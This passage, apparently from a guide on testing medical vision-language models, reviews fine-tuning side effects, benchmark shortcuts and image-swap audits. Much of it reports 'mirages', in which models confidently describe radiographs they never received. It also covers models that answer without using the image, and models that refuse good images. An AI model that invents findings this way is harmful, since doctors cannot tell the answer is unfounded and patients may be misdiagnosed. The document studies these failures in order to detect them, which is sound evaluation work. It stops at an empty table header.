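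The six tests in the table mostly measure medical knowledge through questions that offer a few fixed answers. In the Qwen2 pairs, knowledge held up, but instruction following and mathematics got worse. Small losses on medical exams are therefore weak evidence that a system can still calculate a dose from kidney function or return its answer in a fixed format.

### What medical fine-tuning adds and takes away

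Developers make many medical VLMs by fine-tuning a general VLM on medical images and text. This second round of retraining can cause the same kind of side effects as the first, and its benefits are uneven.

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compares two general VLMs with medical counterparts: Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. The models looked for brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest radiographs, melanoma in skin images and invasive breast cancer on tissue slides. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images and six wordings of the question. On brain tumours, the easiest task, MedGemma had an F1 score of 83 and Gemma 70, but LLaVA-Med scored 25 and LLaVA 66. On breast cancer slides, MedGemma scored 38, lower than Gemma. The LLaVA comparison is less reliable than the Gemma one because the general model was a later version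 (1.6) than the medical one (1.5).

Small changes in wording often affected accuracy more than medical training did. MedGemma was right about pneumonia 56% of the time when "pneumonia" was option A and 75% when it was option B. LLaVA-Med was right exactly 50% of the time on all six wordings, which is what a model would score if it gave every patient the same answer.

The wording also affected how often the models gave no clear answer. McLaughlin and colleagues call these responses refusals, but most are hedges and have little to do with declining a harmful request. Across all four tasks, MedGemma gave no clear answer 1% of the time when the prompt ended with "Answer in one word" and 38% without that instruction. The figures for Gemma were 22% and 20%, so the medical version hedged less than its parent with the instruction and more without it.

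Hedging would be useful if the model hedged on the cases it would otherwise get wrong, but MedGemma did not. Without the one-word instruction, its correct answers fell from 68% to 36% of all cases, while its wrong answers fell only from 32% to 27%. Among the cases it answered definitely, accuracy dropped from 68% to 57%. A hospital that sent the hedged cases to doctors would give them more work and have a less accurate model for the rest.

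Gong, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Med-CMR*, with 16,655 multiple-choice questions about medical images. All four medical models scored below the general models they came from. The Lingshu models are medical versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

| General model | Medical version | Multiple choice, general → medical | Free text, general → medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 26.0 → 14.9 | 28.1 → 32.1 |
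| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 37.1 → 28.9 | 35.4 → 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B | 31.1 → 27.3 | 34.0 → 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lingshu-32B | 33.4 → 30.5 | 41.2 → 43.0 |

Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. MedGemma 4B scored 14.9%, and with this many questions, bad luck can't explain a score that low. A program extracted the answers by matching patterns in the text, and it may have missed the answer in some replies. The model may also have been especially prone to choosing the wrong options, which AI models wrote and people selected for difficulty. When the models could answer in free text, three of the four medical versions beat their general counterparts, which also suggests that the multiple-choice format accounts for some of the loss.

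It probably doesn't account for all of it. Gong and colleagues read 300 multiple-choice questions that a general model got right and its medical version got wrong. The medical models often started reasoning towards the right diagnosis but missed a subtle detail in the image, or diagnosed a textbook disease from one or two striking features.

Medical fine-tuning helps on tasks close to the training data. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives F1 scores of 48.1 for MedGemma 4B and 32.6 for Gemma 3 4B on five common findings in CheXpert radiographs, which were not in MedGemma's training data. This is a reason for a hospital to prefer the medical version for naming common findings on chest radiographs, but it is weaker evidence that the model would reason better about an unusual case.

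*CX-Mind* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the main counterexample to the claim that image training weakens text skills. It describes a chest radiograph model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in four stages. The first stage trained only the language layers, on about 200,000 text-only medical questions and answers. The later stages taught the model to read radiographs and reason in steps. On seven text-only medical benchmarks, the finished model beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by an average of 12.2%, and the paper reports no significant loss compared with the model after the first stage.

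One result in *CX-Mind* doesn't fit that description. On a set of medical exam questions, the score rose from 16.33 to 64.67 after the text stage, then fell to 43.33 in the finished model. That is a drop of about 21 points during the image stages, and the final score is a gain only relative to the very low starting score. On a test of differential diagnosis, the model kept most of its gain, going from 75.89 to 83.24 and then 82.40. The test questions came from the same datasets as training questions, so part of the improvement may be familiarity with their style. The starting model was already a VLM, so *CX-Mind* doesn't show how much the first round of image training had weakened its text skills, if at all.

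### Which tests to rerun

Since neither the size nor the direction of the change is predictable from another model's results, the new backbone has to go through the old one's text tests again. Public exams are a poor substitute for local cases. The makers of MedGemma note that older benchmarks may have leaked into models' training data, and exam questions look little like a hospital record. Four sets of prompts cover the skills that changed in the studies above:

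- Past cases from the hospital in text form, with the history, laboratory values and written imaging report. They should be consecutive cases, including patients who had no imaging, and recent enough that the model cannot have trained on them.
- Prompts with requirements that a program can check, taken from the system's real instructions: the number of diagnoses, the order, the units, the fields that other software reads.
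- Calculations and other problems with several steps, such as adjusting a dose for kidney function or working out the order of events from dated notes.
- Requests that the system should refuse, such as help with forging a prescription, mixed with similar requests that it should answer, such as a doctor's question about the toxic dose of a drug.

The fourth set needs both halves because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless to a doctor treating an overdose. Testers should also run this set with an ordinary radiograph attached, since the new system will receive images and its refusals may differ when one is present.

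Testers should give both backbones identical prompts and count unclear answers separately from wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, they should try several wordings and reverse the order of the options. They should also run the old backbone twice on the same cases to measure how often its answers change between runs.

How much a drop means depends on the number of cases and on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose a hospital runs 500 text cases through both backbones, with these results:

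| Invented result | Right became wrong | Wrong became right | Net change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of 2 points | 40 | 30 | −10 cases | loss of 5.3 to gain of 1.3 points |
| Drop of 12 points | 80 | 20 | −60 cases | loss of 8.2 to 15.8 points |

In a paired comparison of *n* cases, suppose *b* answers changed in one direction and *c* in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the net change, as a proportion of cases, is [(*b* − *c*) ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)] / *n*.

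A two-point drop on 500 cases is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of five points. With 2,000 cases and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to a loss of 0.4 to 3.6 points. Before the test, a hospital should decide how large a loss it could accept and collect enough cases to rule out a larger one. A doctor should also read the 40 cases that went wrong, since a dozen dosing errors would be unacceptable whatever the average.

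A drop of twelve points on 500 cases is too large to be chance. Someone should first mark a sample of the failed answers by hand to see whether the diagnoses are wrong or only the format. If most of the diagnoses are right, a clearer prompt or a more tolerant scoring program may recover much of the loss. If they are wrong, the backbone should not go into use as it stands.

Refusal tests need to be interpreted differently because the acceptable number of failures is close to zero. If a model refuses all 200 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A single new failure is therefore worth investigating, even though it will never be statistically significant.

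### Remedies and how well they work

The most common remedy is to mix text-only examples into the image training. In *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) froze the language model while training on short image captions, because they feared that such simple text would damage its language. They later trained all the weights on a mixture in which just under a quarter of the examples were text only. Lingshu-7B matched or beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all seven of their medical text benchmarks, averaging 52.8 against 48.7.

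This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the training text. When Xu and colleagues retrained the model without 173,000 medical text examples, it got worse on five of seven benchmarks that tested questions about images, but they did not measure the effect on its text skills. Their text benchmarks also leave out instruction following and refusals.

The method of text training also affects how well a model reads images. In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B extra training on medical questions without images. Training it to imitate another model's written reasoning lowered its average on six image benchmarks from 53.5% to 43.8%. Letting it work out its own reasoning instead, with rewards only for correct answers, raised the average from 53.5% to 54.9%. Developers who add text training to repair text skills should therefore rerun the image tests.

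Model merging needs no further training. It averages the weights of the original language model with those of its image-trained versions, which is possible only if they share the same architecture and the weights are available. Zhu and colleagues used the formula

*θ* = *α*₀*θ*₀ + (1 − *α*₀)(*α*₁*θ*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*θ*ₙ),

where *θ*₀ stands for the weights of the original model and *θ*₁ to *θ*ₙ for those of the image-trained versions. They set *α*₀, the original model's share, by hand. The other shares add up to 1 and are larger for models whose weights had moved further.

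Merging Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-VL-7B and two LLaVA models brought the instruction-following score back to 58.1, compared with 58.2 for the original language model. The mathematics score recovered to 57.0, compared with 60.0 for the original and 49.8 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy on a set of college-level image questions fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.1%. Harmful compliance was 15.4%, close to the original language model's level. Merging has the most direct evidence on text skills of the remedies here, but that evidence comes from one family of small general-purpose models. A merged medical model could behave differently. When Zhu and colleagues trained the merged model further, its scores on text knowledge began to fall after about 1,000 steps. A hospital that merges a model and then fine-tunes it on its own radiographs could therefore lose the recovered text skills.

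The last option is to keep the original text model alongside the VLM and send it every case without an image, so those patients get the same service as before. Patients with images still depend on the VLM's text skills, unless the VLM only describes the image and the text model makes the diagnosis.

McLaughlin and colleagues tried that division of labour by having GPT-5.1 answer from the small VLMs' descriptions alone. For pneumonia, F1 rose by about 10 points, to 64 with MedGemma's descriptions and 65 with Gemma's, and the unclear answers disappeared. On breast cancer slides, the results stayed near chance, presumably because the descriptions lacked the evidence. But the models that Yao and colleagues tested did worse with their own summaries. No stronger model read those summaries, whereas GPT-5.1 is far more capable than the VLMs whose descriptions it used. A hospital whose text model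 is no stronger than its VLM should therefore expect less from this approach.

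## Testing what the system says when the image is missing or unreadable

Suppose the invented patient's radiograph never reaches the model because the upload timed out or the software attached an empty file. The model still receives the patient's history and the doctor's request to interpret the attached chest radiograph. A safe system would report that it received no image. Many VLMs instead describe the patient's lungs in the same tone they use for a real radiograph, and the doctor cannot tell from the answer that the image is missing.

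A report-based system doesn't have this fault, because nobody asks it to look at an image. Its radiology report can go missing too, but a program can easily detect an empty text field.

### What a mirage is and how often it happens

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour in *Mirage*. They define a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. In an ordinary hallucination, the model has a real image but gets details wrong, such as reporting a consolidation that is not on the patient's radiograph. If no radiograph loads, anything the VLM claims to see in her lungs is a mirage, even if it happens to be true. A model could correctly report her enlarged heart without an image, because her history of heart failure makes it likely. Checking answers for accuracy therefore does not reliably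 catch mirages.

To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent the questions with no image and, in the main test, no extra instructions. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. Models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate of more than 60%.

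The answers were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a chest radiograph report in the standard format, finding no acute abnormality. GPT-5 answered "kidney" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "heart muscle" when asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist.

Ordinary prompt wording made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, mirage rates rose to 90–100% for most models. The companies' chat websites detected missing images more often than their programming interfaces (APIs) did, probably because of added safeguards. But a line stating that the message had one attachment seemed to disable those safeguards. Hospital software connects through an API, and its prompt may well contain such a line, because developers write prompts for cases that have an image. Testers should use the hospital's real software and full prompt, since a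 trial on a chat website could make the model look safer than it will be in use.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent image, including a chest radiograph and a heart tracing, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered them, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In this prompt, the researchers falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which encourages a model to name a disease. A failed upload could lead to similar answers, but other prompts and models might produce a different mix. An invented normal result would also be dangerous if the patient's real radiograph showed a collapsed lung.

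### High scores without any images

If a model can answer questions about images it never received, its score on an image benchmark may owe little to the images. Asadi and colleagues measure this with the mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

Four models had average scores between 70% and 80% on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Scores tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

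The formula does not correct for lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting 20 points from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%. The distortion is larger on yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 62.5%.

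Individual models also differ from the average. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper show that Gemini 3 Pro answered only 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images, against 68.8% with them, for a mirage score of 47%.

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest radiograph examinations. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

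The way Pal and colleagues built the benchmark may explain how this was possible. GPT-4o wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options from radiology reports, without the images. The training and test questions therefore share patterns, and a model trained on 100,000 examples can probably learn what GPT-4o's correct options tend to look like. The radiologists in Pal and colleagues' own comparison had no such practice with the question style. They were three residents, doctors still in training, who read 200 cases and scored 66%, 70% and 77%.

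Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, responded that such a result means "something is deeply wrong". The result does mean that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read radiographs, but it doesn't show that the other models took the same shortcut. MedGemma scored 83.2% with the images, and running it on the same questions without them would show how much it used them.

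### Announcing the missing image changes the result

To find questions that need no image, benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, comparing this method with simply leaving the image out. The model scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

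The researchers suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question alone when told to guess, but also draws on patterns learned from similar questions when it proceeds as if it had the image. This is a hypothesis, because they did not examine the model's internals, and the added instruction could have lowered the scores in some other way. Whichever explanation is right, telling the model that the image is missing can make a text-only control underestimate how much of a test the model can answer from the words. Testers should remove the image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

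Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning existing benchmarks. Testers first run all the models without images and remove each question that at least one model got right. They then run the models with images on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks, and the models' ranking changed on two of them.

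Many of the removed questions were probably sound. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so B-Clean would discard about half of even a perfect benchmark. On the questions that remain, every model's text-based answer was wrong, which may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. A hospital with a small set of local cases would have too few left if lucky guesses removed half of them. It could instead run each question without the image several times, with the options in a different order, and remove only those that a model keeps getting right.

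### When part of the evidence is damaged

A system often receives an image that no longer shows what the question asks about. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 300 cases from public collections. Radiologists wrote or approved every question and its five answer options, one of which was always an appropriate refusal. They also marked the region of the image that held the answer.

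In one test, the researchers covered the region needed to answer the question with a grey rectangle, so the correct response was to refuse. In another, they mirrored the image, which changed the correct answer only when it depended on left or right. In a third, they left the image intact but asked a question with a false premise, such as how large a left-sided pneumothorax was when the pneumothorax was on the right. Jiang and colleagues call it a silent failure when a model answers such a question instead of rejecting it. A radiologist who had not helped build the tests answered the same questions.

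| | Intact image: correct | Region covered: refused | Image mirrored: correct | False premise: silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 86.5% | 90.7% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 72.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 49.0% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 37.2% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 43.3% | 7.3% | 36.3% | 43.0% |

The gap between the radiologist and the models was widest when the key region was hidden. Even GPT-5.5, which had the highest refusal rate of the 16 models, answered about half of the questions whose evidence was hidden. Silent failures were more common where they could do more harm. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 4.2% of false premises in the lowest-risk cases, such as questions about the type of scan, and 28.4% in time-critical ones.

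Jiang and colleagues also tested six models with the images removed altogether. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 75.0% to 5.3% for GPT-5.5, from 78.7% to 16.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 77.0% to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do use the images, which should be weighed against the ReXVQA result. But 5.3% is far below the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5.5 was probably choosing the refusal option most of the time. Part of the fall therefore comes from refusals, which are what a hospital wants when an image is missing.

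The refusals in MedVIGIL contrast with the confident descriptions in Phantom-0. The two tests used different models and questions, but one likely reason for the contrast is that MedVIGIL included a refusal among the answer options. Developers can do something similar by adding a required output field for whether the image is present and readable.

The results on blurred images are also hard to interpret. On questions that required the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.9% with sharp images, 4.1% with the most heavily blurred ones and 9.1% with no image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model treats a very blurred image as evidence and is confidently wrong. But a refusal would also have counted as wrong in this test, so the scores alone don't establish their conclusion. Testers who blur images should record refusals and wrong answers separately.

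MedVIGIL has other limits as a guide to practice. Its human comparison used one radiologist. The models had to answer with a single letter, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and they might do better if allowed to reason at length. Jiang and colleagues also left testing of whole-file image corruption for later work, so a hospital has to test that itself.

### Repeats on later models

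The problem persisted in models released after the *Mirage* tests. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. They paired each question with its own image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, or a black rectangle. The reported mirage rates run from 57.3% to 75.0%, but the maximum possible is 75% because the denominator includes the quarter of cases with the right image. On the wrong and black images alone, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt 76% of the time, Kimi-K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%.

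These figures are probably too high. The judge was another language model that checked only whether the answer expressed uncertainty, so a VLM that accurately described the wrong image still counted as having a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this type with human labels on 420 responses. The human labels confirmed only 48% of the mirages it flagged. They confirmed 60% of those flagged by a second judge, which also received a caption of the image. By the second judge's count, ten open models answered 45% to 88% of questions paired with blank or wrong images as if the image supported the question.

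Asking models to check the image first helped the stronger ones. When Miah and colleagues asked for a label (related, unrelated or blank) along with the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 15% of the wrong and black images as related, Kimi-K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. The weakest model, BLIP2, labelled all of them as related.

### Why ordinary training produces mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards correct answers whether or not the model used the image. Consider the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average training losses is

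*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when only the question is known, and the second is what remains once the image is known too. The difference, *I*, is the information that the image adds.

The image can add very little information about the answer. Suppose every question in a training set is whether a radiograph shows a pneumothorax, and 95% of the answers are no. The uncertainty about the answer without the image is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if half the answers were no. Even a perfect reading of the image can lower the loss by only 0.29 bits, so training does little to make the model use the image.

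Ordinary training data also contains no cases where the correct answer is to say that the image is missing, so more training on it can make mirages worse. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with their correct images, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. A hospital that fine-tunes a VLM on its own radiographs should repeat the missing-image tests afterwards, even if the original model passed.

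### A test procedure

The test needs the hospital's real software, the full prompt and ordinary patient histories, with only the image changed. The table lists the faults to simulate, the response to expect from the model and the check that should stop the case before it reaches the model.

| Fault | Expected response from the model | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| No file attached | Says that it has no image and reports no findings | Count the files |
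| Black or uniform image | Says that the image is blank | Measure how much the pixels vary |
| Corrupted file, or an image too small or blurred to read | Says that it cannot read the image and asks for a new copy | Open the file and check its resolution and sharpness |
| Wrong body part or type of scan, such as a hand radiograph | Names what the image shows and declines the chest question | Compare the file's labels with the request, and run a small image classifier |
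| One of two views missing | Reports on the view it has and names the missing one | Compare the number of views with the request |
| Another patient's chest radiograph | None can be relied on | Match the patient and examination numbers |

Random noise and everyday photographs belong in the test set too, although they are less likely to turn up in a hospital.

The marking should be stricter than in Phantom-0, where any expression of uncertainty counted as a pass. If no image arrived, "probably a small effusion" is still an invented finding. A reply that notes the missing image and then describes what it would show also contains an invented finding. Automated judges can sort the answers, but a person should read every case they flag and a sample of the rest.

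Testers should try each image fault on several hundred cases, because even after 300 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. They should also include a similar number of good images to count how often the system wrongly refuses.

### Checks outside the model

Jiang and colleagues recommend checking the input before the model receives it. These checks include whether the image is present and the file is intact, as well as its resolution, scan type and expected metadata (the descriptive information stored with the file). If a check fails, the software returns a fixed refusal without calling the model. A resolution check would have caught the unreadable radiology reports in the VALID study.

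The alternative is to train the model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues did this by showing models each training question once each with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. For the last three, the correct answer was to decline. Mirage rates across the ten models fell to between 3% and 18%. Training models to refuse questions that the correct image could not answer worked much less well, leaving Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a mirage rate of 77%.

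Training also made the model refuse more good images. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages on blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, while wrongful refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. At those rates, if a hospital sent 100,000 images a year and 200 were blank, training would cut mirages from about 148 to one and raise wrongful refusals from about 2,600 to 14,800. A program that measures pixel variation could catch nearly all the blank images and would stop very few good ones.

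Simple checks are weaker at catching a wrong image that looks plausible. Miah and colleagues built a filter that uses a separate image-text model to check whether an image fits the question. Without the VLM, the filter let through 10% of the wrong and blank images across all subjects. But on ReXVQA it could not tell the correct chest radiograph from another patient's, scoring 0.497, where 0.5 is chance.

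That failure is partly inherent in the task. "Is there a pleural effusion?" is a reasonable question about any chest radiograph, so nothing in the picture shows that it belongs to someone else. After the training by Ahmed and colleagues, most of the remaining mirages also occurred on wrong images of the same kind. Matching patient and examination numbers is the dependable safeguard, provided the image was filed under the right patient.

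### Comparing answers with and without the image

Some mirages can get past every input check, because a model can receive a good image and still answer without using it. Asadi and colleagues propose catching these with an orchestrator, a program that manages one or more models and decides whether to trust their answers. It asks the model the question with the image, again in different words, and again without the image. If the answer hardly changes without the image, the orchestrator treats it as a possible mirage.

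Asadi and colleagues report that this reduced the mirage rate to zero in their own cardiac system, MARCUS, without loss of diagnostic accuracy. The models inside MARCUS, when used alone, had mirage rates similar to those of the frontier models. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one system tested by its developers, and the method adds at least two model calls per case.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares answers with and without the image, then tests whether the model's internal activity can predict which answers are mirage-like. A hospital that uses a closed commercial model cannot see that activity, but it can still compare the answers.

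The invented patient's history suggests heart failure, so a model might well diagnose it both with and without the radiograph. Matching diagnoses would not prove that the model had ignored the image. The orchestrator should instead compare findings that her history does not supply, such as the side and size of the effusion. If the model describes the same small right-sided effusion without the radiograph, a doctor should read the image before anyone relies on the answer.

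## Testing whether answers follow the image by swapping and masking it

Leaving out the invented patient's radiograph shows what a model says without one, but in daily use the model will nearly always have a radiograph, and its answer should depend on it. Suppose the doctor asks whether she has a pleural effusion and the model correctly answers yes. A tester can then ask the same question about a radiograph from a patient who has no effusion. If the model still answers yes, either it misread the second image or its answer never depended on the first.

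Lotfinia and colleagues built an audit around such swaps in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, the study in which a text-only model answered 55.3% of questions correctly. Evaluating the swaps requires only the model's answers, so a hospital can also run them on a closed commercial system.

### The questions, the systems and the two swaps

The audit has 2,548 yes-or-no questions about frontal chest radiographs from 1,608 patients, in three blocks:

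- 452 questions ask about a finding that is present and that a radiologist has marked with a box, so the answer is always yes.
- 1,400 questions are roughly balanced, with 50 radiographs with and 50 without each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal examinations.
- 696 questions quote a sentence from a report, usually with an error inserted, and ask whether it describes the image accurately.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems with openly available weights. Five are VLMs: the general models Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. The text-only controls were MedGemma-27B, run without images, and DeepSeek-R1-7B. The image-only reference was RAD-DINO, a Microsoft image encoder with a simple classifier added for each finding. RAD-DINO never receives the wording of the question, so it cannot use that wording to guess the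 answer.

For each of the 1,852 questions about a finding, the researchers made two swaps. The same-label swap uses a radiograph from another patient with the same label for that finding, so the right answer stays the same. The opposite-label swap uses one with the opposite label, so the right answer reverses. Two measures follow, both counted over the answers that were correct with the original image:

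- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap.

A high OFR alone proves little, because a model that changes its answer whenever anything changes would also have one. The audit's main score therefore subtracts the changes that occur when the label stays the same:

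swap score = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1,150 of the 1,852 questions correctly. The opposite-label swap changed 48.4% of those answers and the same-label swap changed 25.7%, so the model's swap score is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7. The 25.7% is the rate at which the model changes its answer for any new radiograph, and it is just over half of the 48.4%.

The swap score is also a rescaled balanced accuracy. Each question has one replacement radiograph with the finding and one without, so the replacements form a balanced test set. On that set, the swap score equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, and balanced accuracy is (100 + swap score) / 2, or about 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

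A system that always answers yes gives the same answers after both swaps. Its UAR is 100 and its OFR is 0, so its swap score is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. On the 452 questions where every finding is present, its accuracy is 100%.

### Three kinds of behaviour

Lotfinia and colleagues classified the systems by a fixed rule. A system counted as using the image if the 95% interval of its swap score lay above zero, as ignoring the image if neither swap changed any of its correct answers, and as unstable otherwise.

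| System | Behaviour | Changed by opposite-label swap (OFR) | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | Uses the image | 59.5% | – | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses the image | 53.6% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses the image | 48.4% | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses the image | 53.5% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 15.0% | 46.6% | 48.9% |
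| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores the image | 0% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | Ignores the image | 0% | 55.3% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | Ignores the image | 0% | 40.7% | 43.3% |

The text-only controls do not use the image, by design. LLaVA-Med-7B received every image and still answered yes to every question about a finding. The image affected Mistral-Small-4-119B's answers without making them more accurate. The model changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, for a swap score of 1.4 (95% interval −1.0 to 3.9).

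The systems that use the image had swap scores from 22.7 to 41.8. The image-only reference, a small encoder released in 2024, scored highest, but its classifiers had been trained on about four fifths of the replacement radiographs, which may have raised its score.

Image use also varied by finding. The opposite-label swap changed between 67% and 92% of correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation in the four systems that use the image. For atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), it changed fewer than 6% in three of the four. *ModaLens* found that the multimodal MedGemma-27B was similarly uneven. Without a report to read, the model answered yes at least 97.8% of the time to five of the 14 questions, including the one about atelectasis. A model can therefore have a good average score while hardly using the image for some findings.

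Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, and every system kept its category. Gemma-4-26B scored 34.7, MedGemma-1.5-4B 30.8, Qwen3-VL-32B 26.3 and Mistral-Small-4-119B 0.8. CheXpert comes from a different hospital, but its labels are also derived from reports, so the repeat does not rule out errors from that kind of labelling.

### How a model without images beat two with them

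The text-only MedGemma-27B had higher overall accuracy than Mistral-Small-4-119B and LLaVA-Med-7B because it answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. That gave it 91.8% accuracy on the block where every finding is present. On the balanced block it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering no.

These figures exclude unanswered questions. The text-only model declined 251 of the 696 sentence questions because it had no image. Counting every unanswered question as wrong lowers its accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%, still above the two VLMs.

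A fairer comparison uses only the 1,976 questions that need the image and scores them by balanced accuracy. On the questions both models answered, Gemma-4-26B, the best of the VLMs, led the text-only MedGemma by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9). Qwen3-VL-32B led it by 7.7 points and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. These leads are too large to be chance, but small for models meant to read images.

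The leads of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B over the text-only model also came from the questions about findings. On the report sentences, neither had a significantly higher balanced accuracy. Most of the inserted errors changed a location, a severity or a device, which a radiologist would check against the image. But a fifth of the faulty sentences contained only a spelling mistake or a word that sounds the same as the correct one, so the report sentences are a less exact test of reading radiographs.

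### Noise and a photograph of a cat

Lotfinia and colleagues also ran the questions with no image, with random grey noise and with a photograph of a cat. When shown the noise or the cat, every VLM answered no to every question about a finding, except LLaVA-Med-7B, which kept answering yes.

A model can reasonably answer "no" when asked whether a photograph of a cat shows pneumonia, but it would give the same answer if it defaulted to no for any unfamiliar picture, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Accuracy after the swap depends on the answer key, because a constant no scores 0% on the block where every finding is present and 53.6% on the balanced block. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of its correct answers, mainly because it had mostly answered no before the swap.

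Removing the image has another weakness when the text already reveals the answer. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a case where GPT-5 mini received a blank placeholder instead of a heart tracing. It invented details of the tracing (a mirage) and still chose the correct diagnosis. The unchanged answer shows that the model could answer correctly without the tracing, but not whether it uses a tracing when it has one. An opposite-label swap is more informative because the model still receives an ordinary medical image.

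### Covering the marked region

Swapping the radiograph changes the whole image, so it cannot show which part affected the answer. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues took the 452 radiographs on which a radiologist had drawn a box, blacked out the boxed area and asked the same question again. They then counted how many correct answers changed.

A black rectangle might change an answer simply because it looks unusual. The researchers therefore also covered an area of the same size in two other places. One was the corner farthest from the finding, and the other was a matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

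| System | Finding covered | Far corner covered | Matched position covered |
|---|---|---|---|
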